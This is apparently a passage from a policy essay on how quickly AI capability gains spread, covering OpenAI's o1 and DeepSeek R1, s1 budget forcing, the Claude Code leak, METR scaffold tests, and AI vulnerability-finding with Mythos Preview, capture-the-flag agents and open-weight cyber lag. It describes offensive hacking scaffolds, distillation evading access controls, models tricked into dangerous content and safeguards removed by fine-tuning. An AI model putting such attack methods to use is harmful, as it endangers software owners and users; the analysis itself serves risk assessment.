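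Outsiders still build scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize also ran Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the guards' patrols. But in a contest for open-source systems, ARC Prize found that one notebook got its best result with all its extra components switched off. Cost is also an obstacle for outsiders, since every Astra run in the table cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize allows for an outside submission.

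A feature inside a company's service is easier to control than a public scaffold. The company can test it before release, charge for it or switch it off, as Land found when he lost tool calls. This removes part of the pessimist's worry about techniques that nobody can withdraw. But the company's control doesn't help an independent tester who tests the model without the feature. With only the Standard harness, that tester would have recorded at most 62.7 percent for a model that scores almost 100 percent with settings OpenAI sells to its customers.

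## Two techniques that companies kept to themselves

The hidden reasoning that only OpenAI can restore in GPT-6 Astra goes back to o1, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 without publishing its training method or letting users read its raw reasoning. Anthropic kept the source code of Claude Code, its scaffold for programming, private until a packaging error exposed about 512,000 lines of it on 31 March 2026. The optimist argument depends on discoveries soon becoming public, so techniques that companies keep secret are a harder test of it than published prompts. OpenAI's secrecy gave it about four months before a rival published a comparable model. Anthropic's scaffold became public by accident, but it is doubtful that rivals had much to gain from it.

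### What OpenAI revealed and what it withheld

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described the idea behind o1 in general terms. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason effectively before answering, whereas chain-of-thought prompting gets a finished model to write out its steps. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to reason about a question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the problems, o1-preview 44.6 percent and the full o1 74.4 percent.

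The announcement gave no training recipe, and users saw only a model-written summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the raw reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating users. For this to work, it could not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show customers unpolished reasoning. It also cited "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning. As a developer, he disliked the decision because he could no longer see how the model had handled a complex prompt.

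The secrecy was therefore only partial. Competitors who read the announcement learned that reinforcement learning on written reasoning worked, roughly how well, and that it kept improving with more computing. Knowing this helps a research team choose between several uncertain approaches, even if the team must still work out the details.

### Four months from o1 to R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek replied first.

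| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 0 | 44.6% |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | About the level of o1-preview, according to DeepSeek |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with weights and a paper | 130 | 79.8% |
| January 2025 | s1, with weights, data and code | At most 141 | 56.7% |

DeepSeek (2024) claimed that its November preview matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. Unlike OpenAI, it let users watch the model's reasoning as it appeared. A forum post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, described the preview as stronger than o1-preview in mathematics, similar in coding and weaker elsewhere. Its author had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. On the evidence available that day, DeepSeek had therefore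 caught up in only a few subjects after 69 days, and it had not yet released the weights.

According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), DeepSeek released R1 in January under the permissive MIT licence and shared more about the training than companies usually do, although it did not release the training data. R1 scored 5.4 percentage points higher than the full o1 on the AIME problems. On GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 77.3 percent. OpenAI had published o1's scores in September, but Fortune (2025) reports that it released the full version only in December. Customers could therefore get a free model of similar quality less than two months after OpenAI's full version came out.

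Release dates are an imperfect measure of how long the secret lasted. OpenAI had the method for some unknown time before it announced o1, so its head start in research may have been much longer than 130 days. DeepSeek had already described the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before o1-preview. DeepSeek matched the September scores in January, but OpenAI may have been testing better models internally by then.

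### How DeepSeek trained its model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper released with the model, explained the method. A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later appeared in *Nature*. Both versions first describe an experimental model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a base model that had learned to predict text and gave it problems with known answers, without worked solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. Software then rewarded attempts that had the right final answer and the required format, regardless of the reasoning.

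The training adjusts the weights so that better attempts become more likely. It compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a stronger influence. If all 16 succeed or all fail, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, so the method needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

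Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. A majority vote among several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's reasoning also became much longer. The model began to reconsider earlier steps and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly used the word "wait" far more often. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1, DeepSeek added several more training stages, including one on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.

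Both o1 and R1 needed new training, not just a better way of using an existing model, but this training was cheap. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for its base model. Much of the difficulty for a rival was having a good base model and people who knew how to run the training, so only a few competitors could respond to OpenAI within months.

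### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get similar behaviour. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted and easy questions, then chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favouring those that had needed long reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on these examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips.

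They also used a trick that needs no training, which they call budget forcing. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it has finished reasoning. The software can insert this marker early to shorten the reasoning, or lengthen it by suppressing the marker and adding the word "Wait" to the model's text, so the model continues. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After "Wait", it reread the question, went through the letters and found three.

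The table separates the effect of the training from that of the trick.

| Model | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| The same model with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

On the AIME, the training added seven solved problems and budget forcing added two. When Muennighoff and colleagues suppressed the marker twice, "Wait" led to 16 correct answers, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added word each led to 15. A difference of one problem is very little evidence that the choice of word matters. Suppressing the marker more than about six times brought no further improvement, and a model that is not allowed to stop can get stuck in a loop. Budget forcing therefore works as an elicitation technique,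 but its measured benefit is small. The training was the main reason s1 passed o1-preview in mathematics, and s1 remained well behind in science.

Majority voting over as many as 64 answers did not bring the original Qwen model up to s1's level. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model already had the ability, because it had seen a great deal of reasoning in its first training, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated it. If so, a model that anyone could download had a large capability overhang, but it took a short round of fine-tuning to bring it out. The choice of examples also mattered. A random 1,000 gave an AIME score of only 36.7 percent, while all 59,000 gave 53.3 percent, though these differences are uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems.

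OpenAI's secrecy did little to stop this project, because the reasoning came from Google's Gemini. The project's next version, s1.1, used R1's reasoning instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1's licence explicitly allows people to train new models on its outputs. Hiding o1's reasoning could still protect whatever was special about o1, but once other capable models displayed their reasoning, anyone who wanted examples to train on could get them from those models.

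### Did DeepSeek rediscover the method or copy it?

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues did this openly with Gemini. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had done it secretly with OpenAI's models, and began investigating with its partner Microsoft soon after R1's release. Fortune pointed out that although OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, the step-by-step answers users saw might have been enough to help train a rival. Fortune also expected that OpenAI would find it hard to prove exactly what had happened.

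OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries to hide the source of the requests, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. It also said DeepSeek was using such methods to train the next generation of its model. If true, these claims would show that DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models by then, but not that R1 had learned to reason that way more than a year earlier.

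In exchanges with the referees of the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' replications had shown that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without copying.

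R1-Zero supports DeepSeek's side, because its score rose by 62 points during training that contained no worked solutions. The evidence for R1 is less clear. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that few details of R1's training data are public, and that DeepSeek probably filtered the data heavily and corrected some of it afterwards to encourage certain patterns of reasoning. Outsiders can therefore check that reinforcement learning produces strong reasoning, but not where every example in the later stages came from. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms.

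Better control of access to its models could have prolonged OpenAI's lead if DeepSeek needed their outputs, but would have made little difference if DeepSeek found the method by its own research. The replications make independent research the more likely explanation for R1's basic method, though copying could still have saved DeepSeek time. Later competitors can evidently use either route. ASIS International reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have told Congress that they detected distillation campaigns from China, and OpenAI's memo suggests that its attempts to stop them have not fully worked.

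### Why four months was not a decisive lead

A lag of 130 days, or 0.36 years, is just inside the range of 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive if progress were much faster than today's. By his reasoning, a lead that short would be enough only if technology in general were changing about 84 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

The acceleration in Kokotajlo's argument was not happening in 2024. Scores on mathematics tests rose very quickly, but his argument requires weapons, factories and the whole economy to speed up too, because a project would need more than a better reasoning model to dominate the world. OpenAI was four months ahead in one kind of software, while the rest of the world changed at the usual speed. That lead may be worth a great deal in sales and reputation without making anyone powerful enough to defeat a country.

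Faster progress might also have shortened the lag, as Kokotajlo's correction implies. DeepSeek might have needed 13 days instead of 130 if its research had gone ten times faster.

DeepSeek's quick response to o1 is good evidence for the optimist, but outsiders don't know about methods that companies have successfully hidden. They know about o1 because OpenAI sold the result and explained roughly how it worked. If a company used a discovery only in its own research, competitors would have no announcement to follow or product to imitate, and outsiders could not measure the company's lead.

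The same episode also supports the pessimist, because within 130 days a closely held method had led to a comparable model, R1, that nobody can recall. OpenAI had tested o1-preview for safety before release, and it reported that teaching the model to reason about its safety rules made it much harder to trick. Other developers could reproduce the reasoning ability without this safety training. Guo and colleagues rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the level of GPT-4o, and better when a separate system controls the risks. They warned that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, that its better reasoning makes such plans more practical, and that people can fine-tune away the protections of a public model. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights can also leave out the separate control system.

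### What the Claude Code leak could reveal

Claude Code is a scaffold that runs on a programmer's computer, sends requests to one of Anthropic's Claude models over the internet, and lets the model read files, change code and run commands. The packaging error of March 2026 exposed its source code. Such code can show how a scaffold words its prompts, divides up work, manages memory and recovers from errors. It does not contain the model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, or the training that made the model good at programming.

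Outsiders copied the code and rewrote it, so Anthropic could not make it secret again. But the accidental release did not license anyone to reuse the code, whereas Yang and Huang had deliberately licensed their Olympiad scaffold for anyone to reuse. An established competitor would risk a lawsuit if it pasted Anthropic's code into its own product. It would be safer to study the design and write something similar.

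Much of the design was already public. Six weeks before the leak, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, described its main features. The model works in a simple loop, but it can start additional copies of itself, called subagents, to search through code or plan the next steps. It also receives long instructions, which include keeping a to-do list for long tasks. A rival could learn these things by using the product. The leak could add the exact wording of the instructions and many small engineering decisions, which Hanson would have counted among the thousands of small insights that make a tool effective.

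Customers could already run Claude inside Claude Code, so the leak gave them no better way to use Claude unless somebody improved the scaffold. A rival could gain immediately only by combining Anthropic's design with a different model.

### How much better is a commercial scaffold?

METR's comparison gives some idea of how large that gain might be. METR usually tests models with plain scaffolds of its own, and critics had asked whether these underestimated what the models could do in products that companies had spent years improving. METR therefore ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. It then compared the results with those from two general scaffolds:

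- **ReAct** has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat.
- **Triframe** asks for advice before each action, has the model propose several actions in parallel, and carries out the one that other calls to the model rate highest.

The measure was a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To see how much chance affected the result, METR recalculated the horizons many times on randomly redrawn samples of its data, a procedure called bootstrapping.

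| Model | Commercial scaffold | METR's scaffold | Share of samples in which the commercial scaffold did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

For Opus 4.5, METR's scaffold and the commercial product each did better in about half of the samples. For GPT-5, METR's scaffold did better in most samples, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR concluded that the commercial products did not greatly change either model's time horizon. It had also found no major improvement in earlier tests with other models.

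Different baselines explain much of the contrast with the Olympiad and ARC results, where scaffolds raised scores by 20 points or more. Those comparisons mostly set an elaborate scaffold against a model that answered by itself or used a much simpler method. METR compared two working scaffolds that both let the model act, see what happened and try again. Adding such a loop may bring most of the benefit, and half a million more lines of code may add little on this kind of task.

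METR checked whether its test was unfair to the commercial products. It raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens in case the products needed more text to work with, but the preliminary result hardly changed. It also read through runs in which the products did unusually badly and corrected some scoring errors. METR acknowledged that its connections to the products were still rough and that GPT-5-Codex, a model made for Codex, might do better in Codex than GPT-5, though probably not by more than a factor of two.

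The choice of baselines may also have favoured METR's scaffolds a little. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 had done better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so each product was compared with the plain scaffold that suited its model better. Also, a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that two scaffolds perform equally well. In *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online discussion of METR's methods, someone replying on METR's behalf accepts that its confidence intervals are large. Another participant maintains that OpenAI's models are generally thought to do better in Codex than elsewhere.

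METR's tasks also differed from everyday use because they ran without anyone present, while programmers usually watch Claude Code and Codex and correct them as they go. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering to do more work, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 completed a four-step plan before recognizing that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A user might have told it to start again. Much of a commercial product's code presumably supports the user, for instance by displaying changes and asking for permission, and METR's measure does not capture this benefit.

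### What rivals gained

METR tested the official Claude Code before the leak, so the results do not directly measure what a copy is worth to a competitor. But a simple public loop did about as well with Claude, which suggests that the leaked code was unlikely to make anyone much better at autonomous programming, at least with models of that generation. A rival's model might benefit even less. Anthropic had optimised Claude Code for its own models, and the preliminary results with ReAct and Triframe suggest that a scaffold that suits one company's model may not suit another's.

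But METR did not run GPT-5 in Claude Code or Opus 4.5 in Codex, which would be much closer to the rivals' situation. A good test would run several companies' models in the original program, in a rewritten version and in a plain loop, with the same tasks and spending limit. Some of the tasks should have programmers working with the model, since the leaked code may help most there. If the rewritten version helped other companies' models as much as the original helped Claude, the optimist's claim about transfer would hold for a large commercial scaffold as well as for short research programs.

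Anthropic kept growing after the leak, but its growth is no substitute for such a test. The company kept releasing new models, which may have attracted customers, and demand for AI programming tools was rising. Anthropic could therefore grow even while competitors used its ideas to grow faster than they otherwise would have. It could have grown whether the leak was worthless to rivals, valuable but something they were slow or legally unable to use, or considerably helpful to them. Its growth does make it unlikely that the company's success depended mainly on keeping the scaffold's source code private.

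## Finding software vulnerabilities with widely available models

Step-by-step prompting brought large gains, mostly in school arithmetic, where they were harmless. Gains of that size in finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into computer systems, could do real damage. Since 2024, small teams have achieved comparable gains on practice exercises with models that anyone could use. A public dispute over how much these gains matter for real software began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to a model because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws.

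### Cheap gains on security exercises

Researchers often test hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges. Each contains a deliberate weakness, and exploiting it reveals hidden text that proves success. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such challenges from a training site for secondary school students. The academics who compiled it in 2023 reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. Also in 2024, another academic team solved 72 of the 100 with specially built tools.

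At the end of 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that a model had solved 81 of 85 challenges using only well-known methods. They worked at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. The model wrote down its reasoning before each command, made a plan partway through, and could use common security programs. It got up to 30 turns and five attempts per challenge.

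These studies used different models and left out different challenges, so the rise from 29 to 95 percent overstates the scaffold's effect. The Palisade team's results for GPT-4o alone are better evidence. With the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 challenges in one attempt and 43 in ten attempts. With the new scaffold, it solved 79 in five attempts. The team suspected that the models' training data included some of the answers. But GPT-4o could have used memorised answers with either scaffold, so memorisation probably explains little of the rise from 43 to 79.

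Palisade then offered prizes to outsiders. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe a 48-hour contest with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. They set the difficulty so that Palisade's 2024 scaffold would solve about half the challenges. The scaffold solved 14, and four of the seven AI entries solved 19. The best AI entry came 20th among 403 registered teams, nearly all human. Of the four entries that solved 19, one took about 500 hours to develop, another took 17, and a third was ordinary Claude Code with a suitable prompt.

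Equal scores near the maximum hid real differences, as they had at the 2025 Olympiad. In a second contest with 62 challenges, the scaffold that had taken 500 hours solved 20 and the Claude Code entry solved five. About two thirds of these challenges required contact with external machines, which Palisade's setup handled poorly. Crowdsourcing also missed some of the people most likely to have good scaffolds. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that sell AI hacking tools, but none took part, although another start-up volunteered.

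In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a team led from Princeton University (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied what an attacker could achieve with very little money and no expert help. They gave an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters a budget of eight hours on one advanced chip, which cost less than $36. On 36 of the InterCode challenges, the model's success rate for a single attempt was 58 percent. The team tried five ways of improving it, including more attempts, longer attempts and fine-tuning on the model's own successes. In the best method, which left the weights unchanged, the model revised its own instructions after each failure, based on what had gone wrong, and started again. This raised the success rate to over 80 percent, a relative increase of more than 40 percent.

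Part of the gain comes from comparing many attempts with one. The comparison is fair when an attacker can study a copy of a program privately and restart as often as necessary. It is less fair for a live system that locks accounts or raises an alarm after a few failures, and Wei, Stroebl and colleagues found that the small budget produced much less improvement there. Attackers can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so repetition is more useful than in many other fields.

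These studies confirm part of the pessimist argument. Testers using the then-standard scaffold had reported weak hacking skills, and others soon got far more out of models that were already available. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the same has reportedly happened outside school-level exercises, with outsiders' scaffolds revealing greater cyber capabilities in some models than tests before release had measured. But a practice challenge always contains a flaw and confirms when the solver has found it. Real programs may have millions of lines without a serious mistake, and the location of any mistake is unmarked.

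### What AISLE gave its models in advance

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said only selected organisations could use it. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's testing team, who called the model "extremely autonomous" and compared its skills to an advanced security researcher's. The selected organisations joined Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar models. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first members.

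Anthropic reported thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, but could describe only a few in public because the rest had no fix yet. The dispute came to centre on two of these examples, a 17-year-old mistake in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, replied within two days. Its founder, Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models recovered much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. All eight models he tried identified the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. On the OpenBSD flaw, one open-weight model reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning, another got most of it, and the other six did considerably worse, including one that classified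 the code as safe.

The models had a lot of help. AISLE gave them the one function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the flaw, and often a hint. For FreeBSD, it told them where the incoming data came from, and for OpenBSD, what kind of arithmetic to think about. The models had no tools and answered in a single call. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what these models would find on their own in a complete program. He argues that a good scaffold would narrow down the code for the model, so the scaffold and the expertise in it are the valuable part of such a system, and they are also what AISLE sells.

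Another weakness of the original test was that a model that calls all code dangerous would also have appeared to recognise the FreeBSD flaw. After publication, Chase Brower, an outsider, showed one of the small models the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then repeated the test with both versions. The models found the flaw in the original code every time, but they called the repaired code safe in only six of 19 runs. Only one model was right about both versions every time.

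Even a much lower rate of false alarms would be a serious problem in a large program. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions have a real flaw, and a model finds all ten but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. A reviewer would receive about 510 reports, of which about 500 were wrong. Fort takes the false alarms as further evidence that the surrounding system matters, since something has to filter them. That is reasonable, but the test had no such filter, so it could not show that cheap models with a good scaffold match Mythos Preview.

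### What other testers found

Two other companies soon tested larger public models. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) ran five models eight times each on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, first with the whole file and then with only the relevant function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used a public programming scaffold. The model first divided the file into parts, then separate copies examined each part and could look up other files. The table shows the two models that both companies tested.

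| Flaw and model | Semgrep, whole file | Semgrep, function only | Vidoc, file divided by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | Right function in 7 of 8 runs, but not as the main finding | Partly explained in 8 of 8 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | Partly explained in 2 of 8 | Partly explained in 8 of 8 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed in 8 of 8 | At least two of three elements in 8 of 8 | Found in 3 of 3 |
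| OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | Right function in 2 of 8, but not as the main finding | Two of three elements in 6 of 8 | Missed in 3 of 3 |

Semgrep concluded that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", but its own results for single functions were better than that. Claude Opus 4.6 went from missing the OpenBSD flaw every time to finding it every time, which suggests that dividing the file made a large difference. GPT-5.4 showed no such improvement. The companies also used different prompts, software and scoring rules, and nobody has run the two methods side by side. On two further examples from Anthropic's list, both models reached only partial results with Vidoc's method.

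Both companies also told the models which file to search. Vidoc Security says scanning one file costs under $30, so scanning a project with 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000 unless the scaffold first picks out the promising ones, as Anthropic's did. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with a cheap model and a scaffold that narrowed the search, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a professional penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum. AISLE did not claim to have done the same for OpenBSD.

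Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because it could turn flaws into complete attacks. The tests described above didn't measure that ability. AISLE only asked its models to reason about exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of a flaw, and Vidoc did not attempt any. ExploitBench measures the ability directly, using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. According to the Forum essay, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious level of control on 16 to 18 of the flaws, and OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Carnegie Mellon University developed the test with support from Anthropic, so the comparison isn't fully independent of the company whose model scored higher.

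Evidence from live projects is mixed. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. The Forum essay attributes this to curl's small size and to thorough earlier searches with other AI tools. That is plausible, but Mozilla's comparison has a weakness too, because nobody has published whether the two searches used the same amount of computing and human effort.

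Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Schneier is a prominent security expert, but he also advises AISLE, according to the Forum essay. The published tests support a narrower criticism, that public models with a scaffold to narrow the search could already find some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Those models were much worse at turning flaws into attacks, so Anthropic's reason for caution held up on that point.

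Anthropic was soon not the only company with such a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated attacks on company networks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one in full, and GPT-5.5 became the second within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Completing a simulated attack does not show that a model can break into a well-protected company. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI found Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

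### How far behind the open-weight models are

Nobody can monitor or recall an open-weight model, so the pessimist needs to know how soon such models match the best closed ones, whose weights stay private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

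The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The higher figure comes from the simulated networks. In one of them, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skills or because it loses track of a long task.

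AISI warns that the figures apply only to cyber tasks, so they don't show that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind in biology or any other field. It also warns that the figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A later test supports this caution. AISI and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had overtaken GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-weight model on these tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, though its safeguards did nothing to stop it from trying.

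AISI did not look for the best way to use the open-weight models, so it thinks the results slightly underestimate them. A new public scaffold could shorten the lag without anyone training a new model. Suppose the best closed model's score rises by 5 points a month, from 50 in January to 80 in July, and an open-weight model released in July scores 50, which puts it six months behind. If somebody then publishes a scaffold that raises its score to 60, which the best closed model reached in March, the lag falls to four months. A company that saw the March result and expected to have until September to prepare would have only until July.

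The closed models may also gain 10 points from the same scaffold, which would leave the open-weight model still 30 points and six months behind them. That unchanged gap supports the optimist's case but doesn't help the company, whose defences have to withstand a particular level of attack however good the best model is. The scaffold still shortens the time before an open-weight model reaches that level. AISI's comparison ran all the models in similar conditions, so it is closer to measuring the lag behind the closed models.

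The Princeton result suggests the shortening could be considerable, but it can't be converted into months because the exercises were easier than most of AISI's tasks, and AISI's five attempts already capture some of the benefit of trying repeatedly.

Low prices make scaffolds that call a model many times affordable. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Claude, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The Princeton experiments show that repetition is valuable on tasks where a model sometimes succeeds, but it would not help if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

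### Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them

Software owners can use the same models and scaffolds as attackers. They also have the advantage of knowing their own code, and a single repair can protect every customer who installs it. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others have the same abilities without safeguards.

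Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use this time. In the first weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own and other important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Security firms checked 1,752 of the findings the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 62.4 percent were serious and that 90.6 percent were real, a much better record than that of the small models in AISLE's test.

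Repairs came much more slowly. Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by then. Several told Anthropic they had too few people to deal with the reports, and some asked it to send them more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, but this figure presumably covers only flaws already repaired, so the true average will be longer.

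By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of repairs for 97, according to totals from its public dashboard copied in a message archived by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the dashboard again nearly five months after the launch, when it counted 421 repairs, although Anthropic's detailed list contained only 202. Since May, the number of suspected flaws had grown by about 3,100, from 23,019 to 26,153, while the number of known repairs had grown by about 320. Fewer than one in ten of the suspected flaws had reached a maintainer.

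These totals overstate the danger of the backlog. Many of the suspected flaws are minor, and some are not flaws. Garrity, whose company VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of findings as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent of them as serious. The open-source figures also leave out fixes that partners made to their own products.

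Companies can repair their own code much faster because they do not have to report the flaws to anyone else or wait for volunteers. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to repair over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But a repair protects users only after they install it, and many take a long time to do so.

How much early access helps also depends on whether attackers later find the same flaws as defenders. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and its owner has repaired 90. If an attacker finds ten of the original 100 at random, there is about a two in three chance that at least one of them is still open. If the attacker uses the same model and scaffold as the owner did, the owner will already have repaired most of the flaws they find, so the chance is much lower. Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had repaired a flaw before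 Anthropic reported it, so different searches do overlap. But Semgrep found that models from different companies often flagged different things in the same file, so an owner who searches with only one model may leave flaws that an attacker can find with another.

There is little evidence about actual attackers. Developers increasingly report that criminals and groups linked to governments use their models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that such reports rarely show how much the AI contributed. Nobody can yet tell from the record of attacks whether better scaffolds have helped attackers more than defenders.

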